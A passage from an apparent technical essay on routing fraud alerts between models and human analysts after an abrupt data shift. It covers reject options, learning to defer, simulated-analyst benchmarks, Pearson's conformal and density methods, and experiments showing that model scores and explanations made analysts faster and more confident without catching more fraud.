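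Before the shift, the average flagged order had a 12.9% probability of fraud, well inside this narrower band. Reviewing the whole queue cost the shop about $14,000 a day in fees and errors, including losses from the 60 frauds the model never flags, compared with $20,000 for approving everything. The shift tripled the alerts and lowered the average probability to 4.2%, below the band. Reviewing the whole queue then cost about $25,200 a day, while approving everything still cost $20,000, so it was no longer worth reviewing every alert. Reviewers who never erred would still have been worth their fees, with a total cost of $16,000 a day.

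### An outdated score sends the wrong orders to review

The shop doesn't know p. It has only the model's score, and the shift has made the scores wrong. For orders above $200 from new devices to new addresses, the odds of fraud have fallen to a sixth of their earlier level. Suppose the same fall applies to all the shop's unusual orders, and consider two of them, using the 3% to 85% band for error-free reviews.

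The old model gives one order a 10% probability of fraud, but the true probability is now 1.8%. The shop therefore pays $3 to review an order it could have approved at an expected cost of $1.82.

It scores the other order at 90%. The odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so the true probability is 60%. The shop refuses this order without review, because 90% is above the band. The refusal costs $8 on average, since the customer is honest in 40% of such cases, and a $3 review would have been cheaper. (If the analysts err as often as in the earlier example, refusal is right at 60%. For them, the equivalent mistake is an order that scores 70% and is really 28%.)

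The shop could keep the old scores and correct the rule by raising the limits of the band to about 16% and 97%, the scores that now correspond to true probabilities of 3% and 85%. FICO advised a similar change in 2020, although its clients moved only one threshold.

However, the same shift makes the scores of other orders too low. Familiar orders fell from 90% of genuine trade to 40%, while thieves carried on as before, so the odds that a familiar order is fraudulent have risen by a factor of 2.25. A familiar order that scores 2% now has a true probability of about 4.4%. The shop approves it, though a review would be cheaper. Raising the band for every order would make this mistake more common. The shop would need a separate correction for each kind of order, and to calculate it, the shop would need to know how much each kind has changed.

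Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that they cannot be known exactly in practice. For cases where the costs are also unknown, it proposes a method that limits the rejection rates and uses the classifier's measured rates of true and false alarms. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. Both methods need recent labelled orders, which a fraud team lacks after an abrupt shift.

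### Three times the alerts, the same number of analysts

Now suppose the shop hired analysts for the old workload, so they can review only 1,088 orders a day instead of the whole queue. If they pick flagged orders at random and the shop refuses the rest, accuracy rises to 97.7%, but this is only about a third of the improvement from reviewing every flagged order.

The table compares this with other ways of handling the 3,334 flagged orders. Costs include review fees and losses from the 60 frauds the model doesn't flag.

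| Policy | False declines | Missed frauds | Accuracy | Daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse all | 3,194 | 60 | 96.7% | $69,900 |
| Review all | 319 | 88 | 99.6% | $25,200 |
| Review 1,088 at random, refuse the rest | 2,256 | 69 | 97.7% | $55,300 |
| Review 1,088 at random, approve the rest | 104 | 163 | 99.7% | $21,700 |
| Approve all | 0 | 200 | 99.8% | $20,000 |

With so few analysts, whether the shop approves or refuses unreviewed orders matters more than the reviews. Approving them saves the shop more than $33,000 a day, with no change in staff or workload.

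Choosing orders at random also wastes reviews. Okati and colleagues prove that when a firm can review only a limited share of its cases, it should send people the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most. They compare the two losses case by case, because averages would not show where the gap is widest.

Which orders the shop's analysts should review first depends on what the shop does with the ones they don't review. If it refuses them, a review saves 15 − 38p dollars, where p is the probability of fraud, so analysts should start with the flagged orders that are most likely to be genuine. If it approves them, a review saves 82p − 5 dollars, so analysts should start with the most suspicious. If it does whichever is cheaper for each order, they should start with orders at a 16.7% probability of fraud and work outwards. This is hard to do with an outdated model,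 because an unusual order with a true probability of 16.7% now scores about 55%, and one that scores 16.7% has a true probability of about 3%.

Still, the shop can do better than random choice without a new model. Suppose that half of the 140 flagged frauds are familiar orders and half are unusual ones. Before the shift, both groups of flagged orders were about equally risky:

| Flagged orders per day | Fraudulent | Genuine before | Fraud rate before | Genuine after | Fraud rate after |
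| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 70 | 449 | 13% | 200 | 26% |
| Unusual | 70 | 499 | 12% | 2,994 | 2% |

The old scores for the two groups are still nearly the same, but the shop can see the same day that the unusual group has grown to more than five times its old size while the familiar group has halved. If it is confident that honest customers are behind the change, it can have analysts review the 270 familiar orders and approve the unusual ones. That leaves 20 false declines and 144 missed frauds and costs $15,600 a day, less than any policy in the earlier table, while using a quarter of the available reviews. But if thieves are behind the growth, approving the unusual orders would be very costly. Before taking that risk, the shop would want results from its random sample of approved orders or from a day of reviewing the unusual group.

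Analysts can also respond to a longer queue by spending less time on each order. Raghu and colleagues account for this by assuming that an expert's error rate depends on the effort she spends on a case. The firm has a fixed amount of human effort, decides which cases get none, and divides it among the rest. They applied this approach to photographs of the eye that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm alone on 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and concentrating the doctors' effort on the others cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

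Part of that gain came from having several doctors look at each difficult image, using time that the algorithm had freed. After an abrupt shift, by contrast, a fraud team's queue has tripled, so each order gets a third of the attention unless the team skips some. The 80% and 90% rates in the example would probably fall.

### Ambiguous orders and novel ones

What a person can add depends on why the model is uncertain about an order. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty.

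A case is ambiguous when the model can't recover the true relationship between features and outcome for cases like it, often because the classes overlap. If thieves and honest customers place equal numbers of $100 gift card orders from new devices, and nothing else in the data separates them, the right score is 50% and more training examples won't improve it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a missing feature may cause the overlap. A case can also be ambiguous because the model is too simple for the pattern it has to fit, and more examples won't help there either.

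A novel case is very different from anything in the training data. The model still scores it, but has no good basis for the score. For example, a shop that has only sold furniture would get novel orders if it started selling phone credit. Hendrickx and colleagues list drift as one source of such cases.

For an ambiguous order, an analyst will do no better than the model unless she has information the model lacks, such as from a phone call to the customer. For a novel order, general knowledge may be enough. An analyst in April 2020 knew from the news that people couldn't leave home, and could guess why a customer had bought a desk, a webcam and a set of dumbbells. No model trained on 2019 data had that information. This is probably the best theoretical argument for human review after an abrupt shift. But analysts also learn from past cases, and one who has spent years treating new delivery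 addresses as a warning sign may keep doing so.

The firm can find ambiguous cases from the model's output, such as a score near the middle of the scale. To find novel ones, it can use a separate program that measures how far orders lie from the training data and intercepts those that lie too far away before the model scores them. Pearson (2024) builds one such filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a thesis on fraud detection with changing data. The filter estimates how common orders like the new one were among past frauds and among past genuine orders. If they were too rare in both groups, the order goes straight to the available analyst with the best average record. The system gives such orders priority when they become more common than the training data would predict. Pearson's design relies on the premise that people adapt to unfamiliar cases better than models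 do.

Neither method is sure to catch the orders that cause the trouble in the invented shop. The orders above $200 aren't novel, because the shop used to receive 200 a day and the training data contain tens of thousands of them. The new ones look the same, and only their number has changed. They aren't especially ambiguous either. At a fraud rate of 1.8%, nearly all of them are genuine, and the model overstates their risk. A confidence check relies on the old relationship between features and fraud, while a novelty check uses only the features. If concept drift changes that relationship but each order still looks familiar, both checks can miss an order whose score is badly wrong.

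Sending uncertain cases to people works best for the part of a shift in consumer behaviour that produces unfamiliar orders. Some orders in spring 2020 were unfamiliar in this way, such as a burst of online purchases on a card that its owner had used only in shops. The companies' accounts from the pandemic don't show how many.

### Learning to defer

A reject option depends only on the model. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a system to also take the person into account, which they called learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is unsure about a rare, unpigmented type. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should decide. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is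 the same for every case.

If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best rule is to give each case to whoever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for one model and one expert. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a price. A system should pass on a case with features **x** only if

P(second decision-maker is right | **x**) − P(model is right | **x**) > c

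where c is the cost of asking. In their work both decision-makers are models, a cheap one and an expensive one, but the rule has the same form for a person.

The formula also explains why passing on low-confidence cases often works well. If the second decision-maker is equally good at everything, then the cases where the model is least confident are also those where asking gains the most. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which this breaks down:

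- The second decision-maker is a specialist. They paired a general image classifier with a model trained mostly on dogs, and a rule based on confidence alone sent it pictures of other things, which it got wrong. A fraud analyst who knows card testing well and little else would have the same problem.
- Some cases are hopeless for both, because their labels are close to random. The low-confidence rule wastes its budget on them.
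- The data have shifted, so the model's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy. Their experiment changed how common each type of image was and left the images of each type alike. This resembles a change in the fraud rate more than a change in honest customers' habits.

To apply the rule, a system has to estimate from past decisions how often each decision-maker is right on each kind of case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by staff at Feedzai, describes a design for fraud teams. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud, and a second model, trained on the analysts' past verdicts, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given alert. A third program then assigns the whole batch of alerts to minimise the expected cost of errors, within the number of reviews each analyst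 can do that day. The firm enters those limits when it assigns the work, so it doesn't have to retrain anything when fewer analysts are available.

Earlier methods usually train the classifier and the routing together, so the classifier can neglect the cases people will handle. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, warn that this makes the system brittle, because if analysts become unavailable, the classifier has to decide the cases it never learned. Fraud departments were short-staffed in spring 2020, so such a system could have failed when they most needed it.

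Learning to defer is more exposed to an abrupt shift than the reject option in one respect, because both of its estimates can go out of date. Suppose the invented shop trained such a system before the shift, using analysts with the 80% and 90% rates. For orders above $200, the records showed an average cost of $6.80 for review, $10 for approval and $18 for refusal, so the system learned to send these orders to people. After the shift, review costs $5.33 and approval only $1.82, but the system still sends all 1,100 of these orders a day to the analysts. That is more than the whole team can handle, and it leaves them no time for anything else. This example assumes the analysts are as accurate as before. If the lockdown has also changed how often they are right about such orders, the system's estimate of their accuracy will be out of date too.

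Leitão and colleagues point out that standard learning to defer has no way to adapt to such changes, and that ordinary operations don't supply the data to retrain it. The usual methods need a human verdict on every training case, but analysts in their example see only about 5% of purchases, chosen because they were difficult for the model. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one analyst's verdict per case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses teams whose members change, and a paper cited in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) addresses data that change over time.

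Selective labels make it especially hard to measure how well analysts perform. A chargeback eventually reveals when an analyst has released a thief's order, but the records usually don't show when she has refused an honest customer. A firm can therefore estimate how much fraud its reviewers let through far more easily than how many good customers they turn away. In the invented shop, whether review is worthwhile depends on how many good customers are turned away. If analysts stop 80% of frauds, reviewing the whole queue would cost less than approving everything even if they wrongly refused up to 42% of its genuine orders before the shift, but only up to 1.9% afterwards.

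## Tests of routing on fraud data with simulated reviewers

A firm that wants people to review the cases where its model is unreliable needs a way to identify them. The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. After a shift, however, a model can become less accurate without becoming less confident, and then the cases that most need review never reach a reviewer.

### Confidence after a shift

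In the best-known early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating a model's confidence on images, text and advertising records that differed from the training data. The estimates generally became less reliable as that difference grew. Correcting a model's probabilities beforehand on data similar to the training data did little to prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was more reliable than most alternatives.

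Decision trees, which many fraud models use, show how this can happen. If a tree's last test is whether an order exceeds $500, an order for $50,000 gets the same score as one for $501. The score looks equally confident for both, even if the training data contained no orders near $50,000.

Some newer methods run a case through several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Salem (2025), in *From prediction to trust*, tried three of these on 15,420 car insurance claims, 6% of them fraudulent. Monte Carlo dropout runs one neural network many times, each time with a different random part switched off. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, and the third method combines the two.

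Because fraud was rare, Salem also trained networks on data rebalanced by adding copies of fraudulent claims or artificial ones. This made the networks better at catching fraud but raised their uncertainty by between 65% and 299%. The increase was largest on claims that the networks got wrong, which is useful for routing. But a firm that sends reviewers every claim above a fixed level of uncertainty would get a much longer queue just from rebalancing its training data.

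Salem randomly assigned 70% of the claims to training and 30% to testing, so both sets had the same mix of claims. The study therefore doesn't test a shift, though it shows that uncertainty can identify errors under ordinary conditions.

Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate such measures. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, for example when it has seen few similar cases. A common test checks whether a measure of it can pick out cases unlike the training data. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible strategy for that task differs from the commonly used measures. A measure that is good at spotting unusual orders may therefore be a poor guide to how much the model has left to learn.

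### The Bank Account Fraud data

To compare routing methods, researchers need the correct answer for every case, including those that a bank would normally refuse. Bank Account Fraud, a public dataset by Jesus and colleagues, provides these answers for a million applications to open a bank account, spread over eight months. About 1% of the applications are fraudulent.

Jesus and colleagues trained a generative network on real fraud-detection records and used it to produce artificial records with similar patterns. Each describes a fictional applicant using 30 features, such as income, how closely the name matches the email address, and how long the applicant has lived at the current address.

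### How the simulated analysts make mistakes

The dataset contains no human decisions, and paying analysts to review tens of thousands of applications would be expensive. *FiFAR* (2023) therefore adds verdicts from 50 simulated fraud analysts. OpenL2D is the software that generates them, and *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues) describes using it to produce verdicts on 30,000 cases. Feedzai (2025) announced in a press release that it had made both the software and the verdicts freely available.

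In earlier, cruder simulations, a typical expert was always right about some categories and guessed at the rest. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* favours the experts even more, because it calculates its overall score as if doctors correctly diagnosed every patient the system passed to them.

In the newer simulation, an analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application and on the model's fraud score. The program takes the correct answer and reverses it with a probability given by

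P(analyst refuses | genuine, **x**) = σ(β₀ − αu)

P(analyst approves | fraudulent, **x**) = σ(β₁ + αu)

Here u is a weighted sum of the features and the fraud score, with different weights for each analyst. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The constants β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, and α sets how strongly u affects them.

An analyst for whom β₀ and β₁ are both −1.5 wrongly refuses 18% of genuine applicants and wrongly approves 18% of fraudulent ones if αu is 0. Raising αu to 0.5 lowers the first rate to 12% but raises the second to 27%. Another analyst, with different weights, might be stricter with the same applications. A routing system can use these differences by learning which analysts are better at which cases.

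Alves and colleagues report that their simulated analysts resemble real ones in consistency and in how often they agree with each other. This is reassuring for ordinary conditions, but analysts who agree with each other can all be wrong about a new kind of customer. Alves and colleagues also found that the ranking of routing methods changed considerably with the analysts available, so the best method for one simulated team may not be the best for another.

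Alves and colleagues report that the design for fraud teams described earlier reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average with teams of nine simulated analysts. Much of this research comes from the same group of researchers. Pedro Bizarro, Feedzai's cofounder, is an author of the dataset, the benchmark and the main test of routing after a shift.

### How Pearson created a shift

Pearson ran that test for a master's thesis backed by Feedzai and published a version of the work with four co-authors in 2026. In the thesis, an alert model screened all applications and flagged those with a fraud score above 5.26%. It flagged about 29,000 applications in months four to eight, and 12% of them were fraudulent. The test used only these applications, so the results leave out the roughly half of all fraud that the alert model missed.

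A second model and a team of one to five simulated analysts then share the alerts. Pearson trained the second model and the routing system on alerts from months four to six, used month seven for checks and adjustments, and tested them on month eight.

The data changed little over the eight months, so Pearson created a shift by adding random noise to 20% of the test applications. "High" noise changed each number by a random amount, with a standard deviation twice that of the feature, and gave each category a 50% chance of switching to another. Low and medium noise were milder. Two further settings applied medium noise, one to only the categories and the other to only the numbers.

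The table shows how the second model performed on the altered applications. An area under the ROC curve of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed fraud rates, with each case weighted by the cost of misclassifying it. The last column gives this calibration error after a correction described below.

| Test applications | Area under ROC curve | Calibration error | Calibration error after density correction |
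| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.68 | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Noise in categories | 0.60 | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Noise in numbers | 0.57 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Low noise | 0.59 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Medium noise | 0.52 | 33.5% | 30.8% |
| High noise | 0.50 | 36.2% | 30.1% |

Under high noise, the model did no better than guessing, but its predicted probabilities still varied widely, and many were close to 0% or 100%. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to people would have left the model to decide many of these applications.

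The noise affects the simulated analysts much less, because the program starts from the correct answer and reverses it only occasionally. Pearson also assumed their average skill, drawing each analyst's average cost from a normal distribution centred on the model's own cost on its training data, before any shift. So the analysts remain about as good as the model used to be, even on applications so scrambled that the model can only guess. A real analyst who saw only the scrambled application would probably be guessing too, unless she could find other evidence, for example by phoning the applicant.

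### Two ways to detect unfamiliar applications

Pearson tested two methods, both of which estimate density, meaning how common applications like the new one were in the training data.

The first method reduces the model's confidence where density is low. Each application gets a density score d, close to 1 in familiar regions and close to 0 in unfamiliar ones. The system multiplies the log-odds of fraud (the logarithm of the odds) by d:

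log-odds after correction = d × log-odds before correction

If the model gives a 90% probability of fraud, its log-odds are about 2.2. A density score of 0.1 reduces them to 0.22, a probability of about 55%. A score of 0 always gives a probability of 50%.

As the table shows, this correction helped the second model only slightly, except under high noise, and worsened calibration on unaltered applications. It worked much better for the models that predict whether each analyst will be right. For unfamiliar applications, the system moves that prediction towards the analyst's past average, so it stops relying on detailed patterns that may no longer hold. With this change, noise barely affected how well the system predicted which verdicts would be correct.

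The second method is the filter described earlier, which sends an application straight to an analyst if it is unlike both past frauds and past genuine applications. It uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. According to *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, on average over all cases. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so it fails after a shift. Pearson uses that failure as a warning that a shift has occurred.

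The method works as follows:

1. Choose an error level α, such as 2%. (This is a different α from the one in the analyst formulas.)
2. Using past fraudulent applications, find the density that 98% of them exceed. Do the same with past genuine applications.
3. For each new application, include "fraudulent" in the set if its density among past frauds is above the first limit, and "genuine" if its density among past genuine applications is above the second.
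4. If the set is empty, send the application to an analyst. Otherwise, let learning to defer assign it to the model or an analyst.

On familiar data, no more than about 2% of applications should produce an empty set. If 17% do, the data have probably changed. The system chooses α for each batch, together with the assignments, so that there are no more unfamiliar applications than the analysts can handle.

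Both methods give each analyst a fixed number of cases and assign a whole batch at once. They also take into account that the two errors have different costs. Pearson had no figures in money, so he worked backwards from a common requirement in the industry, a false positive rate of 5%. The alert model meets it with a threshold of 5.26%. If that threshold is the best one, refusing and approving must cost the same at that probability:

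(1 − 0.0526) × cost of a false positive = 0.0526 × cost of a missed fraud

A false positive therefore costs 0.056 times as much as a missed fraud, or about an eighteenth.

It can also be uncertain whether the model or a person should decide a case. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply conformal prediction to this choice, so the system can leave it open. They tested this method on tasks such as image and hate speech classification, not on fraud.

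### Results under five kinds of noise

Pearson compared the two methods with three simpler ones. The first was ordinary learning to defer, without density correction. The second was a reject option, which filled the analysts' quota with the least familiar applications and left the rest to the model. The third sent analysts a random selection of applications.

The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false positive as 0.056. Five analysts handled 40% of the alerts. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five runs.

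| Method | Noise in numbers | Noise in categories | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal | 5.06 ± 0.28 | 4.81 ± 0.13 | 5.18 ± 0.13 | 5.25 ± 0.14 | 4.83 ± 0.21 |
| Density correction | 4.93 ± 0.39 | 4.80 ± 0.07 | 5.17 ± 0.10 | 5.41 ± 0.17 | 5.48 ± 0.09 |
| Learning to defer | 5.07 ± 0.46 | 5.07 ± 0.21 | 5.55 ± 0.27 | 5.84 ± 0.15 | 5.89 ± 0.18 |
| Reject option | 5.36 ± 0.32 | 5.23 ± 0.10 | 5.39 ± 0.22 | 5.71 ± 0.22 | 5.75 ± 0.12 |
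| Random | 5.25 ± 0.06 | 5.31 ± 0.23 | 5.70 ± 0.19 | 6.04 ± 0.18 | 6.08 ± 0.07 |

Under high noise, the conformal method had an 18% lower cost than ordinary learning to defer, a difference far larger than the margins of error. When only the numbers were noisy, the two methods had practically the same cost. The thesis repeats that setting in an appendix, with costs of 4.89 for ordinary learning to defer and 4.92 for the conformal method. Pearson's conclusion that both new methods consistently beat the simpler ones is therefore too strong for this kind of noise.

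The conformal method did better under high noise than under low or medium noise because badly scrambled applications are easier to recognise. Under high noise, it flagged up to 17% of the test applications as unfamiliar, close to the 20% that Pearson had altered. Under low noise, it flagged at most 4%, so it missed at least four fifths of the altered applications, even though the model's calibration error on them was already 25%. A moderate shift can therefore do more damage than an extreme one, because it makes the scores unreliable while the method flags few of the affected applications.

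The density correction falls behind under high noise for a different reason. It never puts the model's chance of being right below 50%, so the system may leave an unfamiliar application to the model and give the analyst a familiar one where her review seems to help more. The conformal method always sends unfamiliar applications to an analyst.

The better of the two older methods also depends on the shift. The reject option beat learning to defer in 78% of the medium- and high-noise scenarios that the thesis lists. In the other three noise settings, learning to defer did better 94% of the time when analysts handled 40% or 50% of the alerts. A firm in the first week of a lockdown wouldn't know which situation it was in. Pearson and his co-authors therefore argue that a system should switch between methods depending on how uncertain it is.

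Costs fell as analysts took on more cases. With five analysts, high noise and analysts' verdicts on every training case, the conformal method had a cost of 5.25 when analysts handled 20% of the alerts and 4.37 when they handled 50%. Pearson attributes this to the design of the experiment, in which the analysts outperform the model on average. The conformal method didn't always beat random selection. In one setting where a single analyst handled half the alerts under medium noise, it had a cost of 5.13, compared with 5.12 for random selection.

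The 2026 paper's abstract also claims better calibration. In the thesis, the density correction gave better estimates of whether the chosen decision-maker would be right when analysts handled 20% of the alerts. When they handled 40%, the share used in the cost table, its estimates were slightly worse than those of ordinary learning to defer under low, medium and high noise.

### Refusing every alert costs about as much

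The thesis doesn't compare these methods with refusing every alert, which would need neither analysts nor a second model. If 12% of the test alerts are fraudulent, as in months four to eight overall, a bank that refuses 100 alerts turns away 88 genuine applicants. At a cost of 0.056 each, the total is about 4.9. The noise doesn't affect this total, because it doesn't change who is a fraudster.

Only three of the 25 averages in the cost table are clearly below 4.9, and the lowest is 4.80. If 15% of the test alerts were fraudulent, refusing them all would cost 4.8, and none of the methods would do meaningfully better. The best result with half the alerts under review, 4.37, is about 11% below the cost of refusing everything. None of these figures includes the cost of analysts' work.

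The alert model flags an application when its estimated probability of fraud is above 5.26%. Pearson derived the costs from that same threshold, so one missed fraud costs as much as 18 false positives. If the alert model's scores are right, refusing a flagged application always costs less than approving it. Analysts and the second model can help only by finding applications that the alert model scored too high, and they lose much of that benefit whenever they approve a fraudulent application.

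In online shopping, false declines are often more expensive relative to fraud. A missed fraud costs the invented electronics shop 10.5 times as much as a false decline, but it costs the clothing shop less than twice as much. With the clothing shop's costs, refusing every alert would be far worse than approving them all, so good reviewers could be worth much more there. Pearson leaves other cost ratios to future work.

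### Why random noise differs from a lockdown

Pearson added the noise after the alert model had generated the alerts, so the noise changed neither the number of alerts nor the share that were fraudulent. In the invented shop, the shift changed both, which is why reviewing every alert became more expensive than approving every order.

Random noise also changes each application differently, often producing combinations that no real applicant would have. In a lockdown, millions of customers change in the same direction, and many start placing the kinds of orders that only a few people placed before. A density filter would probably let these orders through, like the invented shop's orders above $200.

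Account applications also differ from purchases. An application contains a lot of information about who the person is, but a new applicant has no purchase history with the bank, and payment models depend heavily on that history. Somebody opening an account can wait a day for a decision more easily than somebody buying groceries.

Researchers could create a more realistic shift with the same data. They could choose a type of application that honest applicants rarely submit, make it six times as common among them before the alert model screens the applications, and leave the fraudulent applications unchanged. More honest applicants would then enter the queue, and each of their applications would resemble ones the model was trained on. For a fair test, the simulated analysts would also need to begin with the old habit of treating such applications as suspicious.

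## Experiments with human reviewers

Pearson's simulated analysts are given the correct answer and occasionally reverse it, but real analysts have to work it out from the order on the screen. Two experiments with the same three professional analysts measured how often they get it right. Larger experiments outside fraud tested what people contribute when cases no longer resemble a model's training data.

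### Three analysts and one online shop

Both fraud experiments used past orders from a large online merchant whose model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The merchant's system approves orders below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refuses those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, where the model's predictions are least certain, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag.

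In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) gave the analysts 500 orders under each of seven conditions. The orders dated from autumn 2019, and 15% were fraudulent. Analysts could approve an order, refuse it, or escalate it to a senior colleague. At first they saw only the details of the order and the customer's history. Then the researchers added the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that had moved the score most. Three widely used programs (LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter) produced genuine explanations. Two further conditions used placebos that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the IP address.

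| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds refused | Genuine orders refused | Escalated | Average time | Revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
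| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The last column is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the merchant:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine orders refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

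The researchers expect a customer to spend three times the value of the order in later years, so they treat a genuine order as worth four times its value. Refusing it costs 0.8 times its value, because they assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). After talking to the analysts, they set the cost of approving a fraudulent order at three times its value to allow for fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more thieves.

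Approving every order would have been 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed under any condition. But if fraudulent and genuine orders have the same average value, it would have lost 13.2% of possible revenue, compared with 8.9% for analysts who saw the score. At this merchant's costs, review therefore beat blanket approval, at least before paying the analysts. Accuracy is a poor guide among the conditions too. Analysts were most accurate with LIME, yet they also lost the most revenue with it, because they let through more fraud than they did with the score alone. (The paper finds no statistically significant differences in lost revenue, so the ranking of the conditions may be chance.)

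The experiment had no condition in which the model alone decided the orders sent to analysts. It therefore can't show whether the analysts decided those orders more accurately than the model would have, and review raises accuracy only if they did.

The real analysts stopped 49% of frauds and wrongly refused 12% of genuine orders, compared with 80% of frauds and 10% of genuine orders for the invented shop's analysts. At the real analysts' rates, reviewing the whole queue would cost the shop about $18,600 a day before the shift, slightly less than the $20,000 for approving everything, and about $30,800 a day after the shift. This comparison is rough because the real analysts saw mostly borderline orders, while the shop's queue also contains some obvious frauds.

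### Does seeing the score help?

When analysts could see the model's score, they refused fewer honest customers and decided faster, but they caught no more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts rely on the same signals as the model, so the score helps them reach the same conclusion sooner.

Most of the time saved may come from fewer escalations. When an order is escalated, the senior analyst typically does further research or contacts the customer, and the researchers add ten minutes for each of these orders. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders. If the reported averages include the ten minutes, this drop accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The score made analysts less likely to seek new evidence, even though they were still missing half the fraud.

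In an earlier experiment, the score made analysts less accurate. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, all but one of them at Feedzai) tested the same three analysts on orders from the same merchant's review queue, chosen so that about half were fraudulent. Without the score, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per order. With it, they took only 44.6 seconds but were right 51.0% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They also agreed less often on a small set of orders that all three reviewed (63% of the time, down from 77%).

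Part of the fall in accuracy arose because the sample reviewed with the score contained more fraud. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 orders without the score and 104 among 196 with it. Because the analysts approved most orders, the extra fraud lowered their accuracy. If half the orders in each sample had been fraudulent, the same error rates would have given accuracies of 60.1% without the score and 52.7% with it, a gap of about seven points instead of eleven. The p-value for the reported gap was 0.08, which many researchers would not count as significant.

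The different fraud rates in the two experiments can't by themselves explain the conflicting results. In the 2021 experiment, the score lowered the share of frauds that analysts refused from 36% to 25% and raised the share of genuine orders they refused from 16% to 20%, and neither share depends directly on how common fraud is. Small samples may explain some of the conflict, as each condition contained only about 75 to 100 frauds. Both experiments also ran the conditions in a fixed order, starting with no score, so practice may have helped the analysts in the later conditions. In both experiments, the score made analysts faster but didn't help them find more fraud.

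The score might add little because nearly every order in the review queue scores between 500 and 617. From a score of 560, the analyst learns mostly that the model's prediction is uncertain, which she already knows because the order reached her.

After an abrupt shift, the score could mislead analysts through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen. If the model overrates the risk of thousands of honest orders, an analyst who anchors on its scores will repeat its mistake. Neither experiment tested analysts with scores inflated in this way. A firm could hide the scores for the first few weeks, but reviews would take longer. At 79 seconds per order instead of 51, analysts would need 73 hours a day instead of 48 to review the invented shop's 3,334 flagged orders.

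### Explanations made analysts more confident

The genuine explanations made the analysts between 6 and 16 seconds slower than the score alone and did not improve accuracy or reduce lost revenue. Placebo explanations, which showed random features, did about as well. Analysts still felt more confident with the genuine explanations, saying they were sure of between 27% and 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score and 12% with the order data only. They noticed that the placebos were poor and reported less confidence with them, but the quality of their decisions didn't measurably change. A manager who asks the team how well reviews are going after a shift could therefore get a reassuring but unreliable answer.

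In the 2021 experiment, the analysts' accuracy with explanations was between 56.5% and 59.7%. This was higher than with the score alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they did no better than with the order data alone.

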